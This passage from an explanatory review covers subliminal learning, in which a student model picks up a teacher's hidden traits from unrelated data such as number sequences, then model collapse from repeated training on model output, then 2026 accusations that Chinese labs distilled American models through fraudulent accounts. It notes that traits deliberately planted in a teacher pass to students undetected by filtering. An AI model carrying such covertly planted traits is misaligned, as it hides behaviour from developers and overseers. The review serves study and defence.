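As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its internal state moved further and further along this vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students picked up almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a model with no special prompt, that model's numbers passed on the trait. In trained students, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the behaviour.

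This account also explains why some traits transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, the more strongly the vector made an untrained model prefer an animal, the better that preference tended to transfer, with a correlation of 0.75. The vector had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. The account may also explain why transfer fails between model families, since different models represent the same concept in different directions. Vectors from an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting a Qwen teacher's numbers.

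Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything, and later work has found exceptions. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same Qwen model with a different LoRA rank and learning rate. They ran the experiment only once per animal and measured the preference differently, but their results suggest that a vector's failure to steer the model doesn't reliably show that a trait won't transfer.

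### An artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. They fine-tuned Qwen students on 10,000 number sequences at many LoRA ranks and found that the trait transferred at middle ranks but hardly at all at very low or very high ones. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models.

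The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when that prompt was present and in 13 percent when the system prompt was empty. When Nief and colleagues switched on the LoRA additions only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, they recovered most of the effect. For students trained with an empty system prompt, the markers of the chat template played the same role, and training without a template removed the effect. This fits how training works, since every example adjusts how the model processes the tokens that all examples share.

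Feng and colleagues have since traced the inverted U to Nief and colleagues' use of one learning rate for all ranks. Lower ranks need larger learning rates under the usual scaling of LoRA's additions, as Feng pointed out in an earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026). Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U with the shared learning rate, but it disappeared when they tuned the rate for each rank. Transfer was then strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased.

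Full fine-tuning failed mostly because it had too little data. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a smaller dataset was less effective than adding new sequences. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800. The post suggests that this is because new sequences contain new divergence tokens, and only the teacher's real preference is consistent with all of them.

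### Regularisation as an amplifier

Regularisation limits how freely training can fit the data, for example with a low LoRA rank or an L2 penalty, which discourages large weight changes by shrinking the LoRA weights slightly after every update. Feng and colleagues trained students on 10,000 sequences from a cat-loving teacher and found that regularisation made them more prone to unwanted side effects, not less. The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which training changes each weight matrix.

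| Student | Names cats | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank 8 | 62% | 4.3 |
| LoRA rank 128 | 0% | 36.6 |
| LoRA rank 128, L2 penalty | 78% | 1.4 |
| LoRA rank 256, L2 penalty | 79% | 1.6 |

Their explanation is that regularisation favours simple changes. A student can fit the numbers by memorising individual sequences, which takes many separate changes, or by adopting the preference that made all of them slightly more likely, which takes only one. More varied data has a similar effect because each new sequence makes memorising harder. But simplicity can't be the only explanation, because a student that they fully fine-tuned on a million sequences named owls 86 percent of the time, even though training had changed its weights in nearly 2,000 directions.

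These transfer rates are also close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer at each rank. Developers usually choose the learning rate that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. When Feng and colleagues did the same, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred best at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

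### Transfer without a shared start

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether teacher and student need the same starting point. They used small base models, mainly Pythia with 160 million parameters, which comes in several versions with different initial weights or a different order of training data. They counted a transfer as successful if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column shows the median gain in successful runs only.

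| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |

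Every kind of teacher-student pair produced more successful transfers than chance would explain. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but without one the effect is usually very small. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text. Tang and colleagues also got transfer in Pythia by combining full fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

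Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student named them in 57 to 80 percent.

These results contradict the claim by Cloud and colleagues that the effect occurs only with matching models, though both sides agree that matching models transfer traits far more strongly through numbers. The results are consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared starting point is sufficient for the student to move towards the teacher, but not that it is necessary.

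Tang and colleagues got different results with on-policy distillation. They had students continue ordinary web text, screened the text for animal words, and trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities. Pairs with matching models had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is probably because the teacher's distribution includes a probability for "bear" at every position, whether or not the word appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer, though some remained between matching models.

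### Where the studies still disagree

Most of the dispute about LoRA comes from differences in learning rate and amount of data. Three disagreements are harder to explain away.

One is about the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while plain SGD uses the same learning rate for all of them. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Tang and colleagues' results show that this can't be true in general. Feng and colleagues also got SGD to work with 100,000 different sequences, though not with 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. But Nief and colleagues reported success with SGD on a small dataset. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it using the same settings, and nobody has explained why.

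Studies also disagree about whether the order of the numbers matters. In larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect, which suggested that the signal lies in the sequences. Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, matching only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. These sequences kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia but 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Because the method was the same, this looks like a real difference between the two model families.

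The most direct conflict in the evidence concerns the steering-vector account, which was meant to explain transfer from teachers that had only a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate a steering vector if their teacher had one, but not if their teacher had only a system prompt. Blank and colleagues did find such imitation in students of prompted teachers, though the two studies may measure imitation differently.

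### A skill learned from unrelated answers

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a skill could transfer in the same way. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to count how often a letter appears in a list of words. This teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the researchers removed any example that mentioned counting letters or spelling. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the teacher's text and tested its letter counting:

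| Model | Correct counts |
|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 27.3% |
| Qwen with the best instructions in its prompt | 29.8% |
| Qwen trained on the untrained model's answers | 26.6% |
| Student, LoRA in all layers | 44.1% |
| Student, LoRA in attention parts only | 59.8% |
| Teachers | 95.2–97.6% |

The transfer didn't work across model families. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 percent, about the same as its score before training and the score of a control student. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9 percent.

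The researchers also trained a steering vector directly on the counting task. It reached 48.8 percent but produced no correct answers when the count was higher than any in the training data. The better student was correct in 11.1 percent of those cases, so a single vector doesn't capture all that the student learned. Blank and colleagues studied preferences created by system prompts, whereas this teacher had learned its skill by fine-tuning, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

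Qwen could already count letters to some extent, so the answers may have strengthened an existing skill. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also had models predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that no model could have met in pre-training. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text learned part of the task. Its predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's. A student trained only on the teacher's sampled text did no better than always guessing the average, but it learned to answer in the right format every time, so format again transferred far more easily than content.

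### What filtering can catch

Filtering works on anything a reader can recognise, and better filters catch more of the subtle cases in ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues studied instruction data from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, after an earlier filter had removed all the references it could find. About one example in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer model used as the judge rejected about half of these. Students trained on newly generated data that had passed this judge named Catholicism about half as often at rank 1. These leftover traces probably explain why prose carries traits between model families better than numbers do.

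Filtering can't remove a signal that consists of slight differences in the frequency and order of harmless tokens. It also doesn't help much with on-policy distillation, where the teacher influences the student through its probabilities.

Testing the student can also miss a hidden trait. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the student almost never said it for the first thousand steps. A system prompt different from the one used in training can also hide the trait, so Nief and colleagues' results suggest testing with the same one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead describes a way to identify a hidden trait from a student's LoRA weights, without access to the training data.

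Developers who know which trait they are worried about can also limit it during training. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that applied only when the student moved too far in the direction of a chosen trait, which reduced misaligned answers from 29.6 to 6.5 percent with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Feng and colleagues found that general penalties on weight changes made transfer stronger. The two results are compatible because a general penalty still allows one simple change in the trait's direction.

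How much hidden transfer happens in commercial training is unknown. Most experiments use a single teacher with one exaggerated trait and very uniform data, whereas developers mix data from many sources. But developers often use teachers and students that start from the same model. For example, when Ma and colleagues combined specialists by distillation, the teachers and the student all came from the same fine-tuned model. Traits deliberately planted in a teacher can also pass to its students, at least in part, so hidden transfer is a security concern as well as a source of accidents.

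The *Nature* paper therefore suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from, as well as how models behave. The risk from innocent-looking data is highest when teacher and student share a starting point, which developers could check if they knew the teacher's origin. They could then choose a teacher from another family, though such teachers often give worse results in reasoning. Outsiders can't always tell whether two models are related, as with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, so this check depends on the models' makers disclosing their origins.

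The teacher's own training data also matter. Tang and colleagues made several teachers with about the same fondness for bears by fine-tuning them on documents that stated the preference in different places. The teachers' students acquired clearly different amounts of this fondness, so testing the teachers' behaviour would not have predicted the difference. If someone later finds a fault in a teacher, a record of where each student's data came from would help identify the students that need testing again, though it can't reveal an unknown trait.

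## Repeated training on model output

A student model can become a teacher when its answers enter the next model's training data, either because developers put them there or because people posted them on the web. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety that occurs when models repeatedly train on the output of earlier ones. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that subliminal learning, by contrast, takes only one round and may pass on something harmless.

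### A bell curve that shrinks

Suppose a program draws $M$ numbers from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draws $M$ numbers from the fit, and repeats. (Maximum likelihood picks the distribution that makes the sample most probable, which is also the aim of cross-entropy training.) The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. They lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the fitted variance is $1 - 1/M$ times the true variance. After $n$ rounds, the expected variance is

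$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n \sigma_0^2$$

With $M = 100$, an average of about 37 percent is left after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep much more raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13 percent.

Correcting the bias by dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Random rises and falls multiply, so a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original variance. The mean also drifts, because each fit is centred on a slightly wrong value.

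Rare cases disappear first. If the variance falls to 37 percent of its original value and the mean does not change, the share of draws more than three original standard deviations from the mean falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. Rare categories are also the most likely to be lost. A category with probability $q$ is missing from a sample of $M$ draws with probability $(1-q)^M$. With 100 draws, a category with a probability of 10 percent is almost never missing, but one with a probability of 1 percent is missing 37 percent of the time, and one with 0.1 percent is missing 90 percent of the time. Once a category is missing, the next fit gives it a probability of zero, so it never comes back.

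Larger samples slow the collapse, but stopping it requires samples that grow quickly from round to round. If the sample size in round $t$ is $M_t$, the expected variance stays above zero only if the sum of $1/M_t$ over all rounds is finite. Starting with 100 draws and doubling the number each round preserves about 98 percent of the variance indefinitely, while increasing it by 100 each round only delays the collapse. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves for simple models of this kind that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or older data stay in the training set.

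### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues were the first to demonstrate model collapse in language models, in a 2023 preprint. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original, which they used to train the next generation of the model.

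In one example, the prompt was about the design of medieval church towers. The first model continued with muddled sentences about churches. The fifth generation after it wrote a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the text became less varied, with more of it assigned a high probability by the first model, but it also picked up errors that the first model would never have produced. Penalizing repeated phrases made the results worse.

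When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. These models trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason for the difference. The models generated their text with beam search, which removes unusual phrases before any model trains on the text. Ordinary sampling would probably have preserved more variety.

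### Replacing data or adding to it

In the main experiment, each new dataset replaced the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this is unrealistic, because old data stays on the web after a model is trained. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They had each model write a new collection of the same size, then trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

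When new stories replaced old ones, the loss on the original kind of story rose with every generation. When the stories accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Replacement did more damage at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. At 0.3, a model choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent produces the less likely one less than 0.1 percent of the time.

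Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, with $d$ weights to estimate and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each round adds $T$ examples whose answers come from the latest fitted model, plus fresh noise. Let $e_n$ be the error that the noise in round $n$ alone would cause. If the new data replace the old, the errors simply add up:

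$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n$$

If the data accumulate, the new examples make up only $1/n$ of the training set, so their noise shifts the estimate by only $1/n$ as much:

$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

The test error depends on the square of these shifts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore get

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

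The next table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error. In the middle column, each model trains only on text generated by the previous model, with the same amount of data as in the last column.

| Rounds | Replaced, same size | Replaced, growing | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

Even when the error is bounded, accumulating model output can be much worse than training on the same amount of real data. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the model has 100 times as much data as the first model, but its error is 1.63 times as high. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's.

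The bound also doesn't hold for every model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse severely. Gerstgrasser and colleagues themselves found that an image generator trained on accumulated pictures of faces slowly got worse. Its faces still varied in major features such as gender, but it no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

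### Does a little synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They also studied linear regression, but with synthetic answers that are systematically wrong, not just noisy. If a share $p$ of the $n$ training examples is synthetic and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic answers are from the real ones, the test error for large $n$ is approximately

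$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling. They warn that this can happen even if only 1 percent of the data is synthetic.

How much this matters depends on the share of synthetic data and on how far synthetic answers are from real ones. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a synthetic share of 1 percent adds an error of 0.0001. The first term is larger than that until there are 10,000 examples per weight. For comparison, the K2 Team pre-trained its largest model on about 40 tokens per weight, though a language model is only loosely comparable to a linear one. At a synthetic share of 50 percent, the added error is 0.25, 2,500 times as much. Halving the distance between synthetic and real answers cuts the added error to a quarter.

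Dohmatob and colleagues also tested a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple stories. With synthetic stories added, the model improved more slowly as the amount of data grew. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually but didn't observe this directly. In both this experiment and the one on TinyStories, the stories treated as real came from much stronger language models, so the experiments compare good synthetic data with worse synthetic data.

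A second objection is that accumulation only delays the harm. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators on a fixed set of real photographs plus a growing number of generated ones. The error had doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use this dispute in *Position* to show that researchers often mean different things by "collapse".

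### Eight definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some concern error on real data, which may rise sharply, rise at all, or grow without limit. Others concern the shape of the distribution, such as shrinking variance, lost rare cases, blurred categories or invented data. Another concerns how much a model gains from more data. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any rise in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth, so each group's conclusion was right by its own definition.

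Even a single paper can mix definitions. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare cases, but in their theorem about normal distributions, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean drifts. In their language model experiment, perplexity on real text rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, which isn't collapse under several of the eight definitions.

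Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how long total collapse would take. In the example with separate categories, the expected number of rounds until only one category is left is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of such a collapse. This is reassuring only about total collapse, because a single round of sampling could lose a fact that appears on only one web page.

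They forecast that error will not grow catastrophically or without limit if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, but that models will lose some rare cases, and nobody knows how many or how fast. Schaeffer was also a main author of the accumulation paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of it. The later *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) is less optimistic, concluding that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier analyses implied and that adding a small fixed share each round isn't enough.

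### Stronger teachers and human sources

Developers rarely train a model only on unfiltered text from its own predecessor. Much of their data still comes from people, including text collected before chatbots became common, and rephrased web pages keep the original facts. In most fine-tuning, the teacher is also stronger than the student, so the student can gain from the teacher's text even if it is less varied than human writing.

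In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) analyze many models training on each other's output. They draw an arrow from each source of data to each model that trains on it. A source is stable if it never changes, like human data or a teacher that is no longer being trained. A model's error stays under control if the model and everything that feeds it can be traced back to at least one stable source. This would explain why distillation works even when every answer is synthetic. The student may inherit the teacher's errors, but they don't multiply from round to round.

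However, one good source of data isn't always enough to keep a model accurate. In one of their examples, a model trains on data from a stable source and from a second model that learns only from its own output. The second model drifts further from the truth each round, and its data makes the first model drift too. These results are for regression and similar statistical models that share the same target, so they are only a rough guide to language models. But they suggest that developers should ask where each teacher's data came from, as well as how much human data they have left.

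### What a checker adds

When a model trains on its own output, each round can lose information about the real world but can't add any, unless a checker supplies it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Beyond Model Collapse* with a small model trained to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the model's first answer was correct 20.2 percent of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was correct 60.4 percent of the time, but the one it rated most probable was correct only 19.2 percent of the time.

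So the model could often produce a correct answer but couldn't identify it. Picking one candidate out of 50 takes up to $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits of information, which the model lacked but a checker can supply. Training on the chosen answers then puts this information into the weights. By contrast, training on unchecked answers produced models worse than the one that wrote the answers, even with more data.

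The checker doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the generator is wrong with probability $p$, and the checker keeps a share $\phi$ of correct answers and $\psi$ of wrong ones. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, or

$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Without a checker, $\psi = \phi$ and the generator must be right more than half the time. If the checker keeps 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, the generator can be wrong up to 90 percent of the time. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, a simple classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below this threshold and perfectly wrong if it is above. Real models change less abruptly. A stronger model isn't always a better checker. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries, selecting among them with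 Llama 3 gave worse results than selecting with Llama 2.

Over many rounds of training, errors in the checker that filters a model's output come to limit how much the model improves. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. With a checker that removed poor images, the digits became about as clear as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a checker, they became badly degraded. They also proved, for linear regression, that repeated filtering moves the model towards the values built into the checker, even where these differ from the true values. Early gains then level off or reverse unless the checker is unbiased. A program that runs tests on code can be nearly unbiased, unlike a model that judges essays.

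Filtering can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues cite a proof by Ferbach and colleagues that repeatedly training a model on the answers people prefer raises the average rating but leads the model to produce only the highest-rated kind of answer.

### Narrowing variety

Variety can fall long before a model stops working. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained image generators on their own output, starting with up to 32,768 small photographs. The generators produced new images at first, but after several rounds they could only copy images from their training data. Variance was a poor warning sign because it hardly changed, even as the images bunched into many small clusters. The entropy of the training data was a much better one, and its correlation with the logarithm of a novelty score was 0.91. Choosing more varied images for each round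 slowed the decline.

Research on language models has mostly compared the answers of finished models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how varied the answers of more than 70 models were on 100 open-ended requests. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long passages word for word the same.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that models' metaphors about time don't fall into two clusters, contrary to the best-known example. The original study had also compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which would be less alike in any case. After allowing for this, they still found some similarity. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so at least part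 of the lost variety is still in the models. They leave open whether the effect is real.

Human answers are a better comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), published a month later, compared answers from 23 models with answers from people in 13 languages. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language, and the difference was statistically significant for 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. The narrowing is therefore probably real, though its measured size depends on how researchers define similarity.

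None of these comparisons shows that training on model output is the cause, because models also share much of their web data and developers train them to score well with similar judges. Model-written data could add to the effect because many student models learn from the same few teacher models, teachers given similar prompts tend to write similar text, and filters remove unusual answers. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of linear regression in which models that all trained on each other's output became more accurate but also more alike.

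Using several teachers may help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that variety across models protects against the gradual narrowing of ideas. In the multilingual study, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. Adding a second teacher therefore makes training data more varied than sampling the first one again, but different teachers' answers are still too similar to replace human writing.

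## Distilling a competitor's model

A developer can buy answers from a competitor's model if that model is a better teacher than any it can build. Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Google and OpenAI themselves offer customers distillation as a service. Using a rival's answers to build a competing model is more contentious. The practice became a dispute between governments in 2026, after American developers accused Chinese developers of doing it on a huge scale without permission.

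### What an answer gives away

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text requires only the text. The student can differ from the teacher in design, vocabulary and starting point. A provider that sells answers is therefore also selling training data, and has no technical way to stop customers from training on the answers they read.

A provider can withhold its model's token probabilities, which prevents competitors from using soft targets or the usual form of on-policy distillation. They can still ask the model to grade a whole answer, but this gives them one number per answer instead of one per token.

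Withholding the reasoning probably matters more. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the student's gain in mathematics came from the teacher's reasoning rather than its finished solutions. Anthropic's Claude models reason before they answer, but according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, customers using its programming interface receive this reasoning only in encrypted form, which they send back with their next message so that Claude can continue from it.

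A model's work as an agent is harder to protect from distillation. The customer has to see the commands the model runs and the files it changes, and a student model would learn to copy those actions.

### The accusations

According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people apparently linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

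In February 2026, three American companies made accusations. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation. Google described an attack with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, as Lawfare reported. The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

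- MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, about four fifths of the total, mainly on coding and tool use by agents.
- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million, on similar subjects and on computer vision.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000, less than 1 percent. It asked for reasoning, had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and had it rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms that would pass censorship.

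Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to it. MiniMax evidently thought the newest model's answers were more valuable.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, published a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. He said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he also argued these abilities may not last as detection improves.

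Anthropic made a larger accusation on 10 June, in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It said that almost 25,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In July US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

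On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also claimed that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

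Some details in the advisory are puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both models came out after that period ended, and long after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and given the wrong dates. They also say Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released publicly.

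The same month, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distillation, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. It now attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July, from more than 3,500 accounts, to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two figures can't be added together. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

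China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless and threatened countermeasures. Chen and Li (2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*) add in the state-run Global Times that the agencies provided no evidence. Anthropic has at least explained some of its reasoning. For example, it matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. But outsiders can't check the records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

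Chinese researchers' own publications are independent evidence of the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training data in languages other than Chinese. These projects were reported openly, though, and the one with a published size is far smaller than Anthropic's counts.

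### How much data is that?

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. The examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models averaged about 5,300 tokens, so a range of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per exchange seems reasonable for a rough comparison:

| Data | Exchanges or examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.15–1.5 billion |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 3.4–34 billion |
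| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 13–130 billion |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 29–290 billion |
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 150–1,500 billion |
| Gudibande and colleagues' ChatGPT answers | about 87,000 | up to 0.15 billion |
| DeepSeek's examples for distilling R1 | 804,745 | 4.3 billion |
| Fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model | – | 330 billion |

The first five token counts are estimates, and the rest are published figures.

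By this estimate, DeepSeek collected much less text from Claude than its R1 dataset contains, if the February count is complete. MiniMax collected several times as much text as that dataset contains. The larger Alibaba count implies an amount of text comparable to what a very large model uses in its whole fine-tuning stage. Even the upper end of that estimate is only about 5 percent of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train its largest V4 model, so such data could replace much of post-training but very little of pre-training.

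The number of useful examples is probably much smaller than the number of exchanges, because an agent may need 50 exchanges to finish one task, and each request usually repeats the earlier conversation. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover about 260,000 tasks. That is still more than the 100,000 examples Raoof and colleagues used to train what was then the best agent model with open data. Some exchanges may not have been for training, since the US agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude for its own software development. But Anthropic could only count the traffic it detected, so the actual number of exchanges may be higher.

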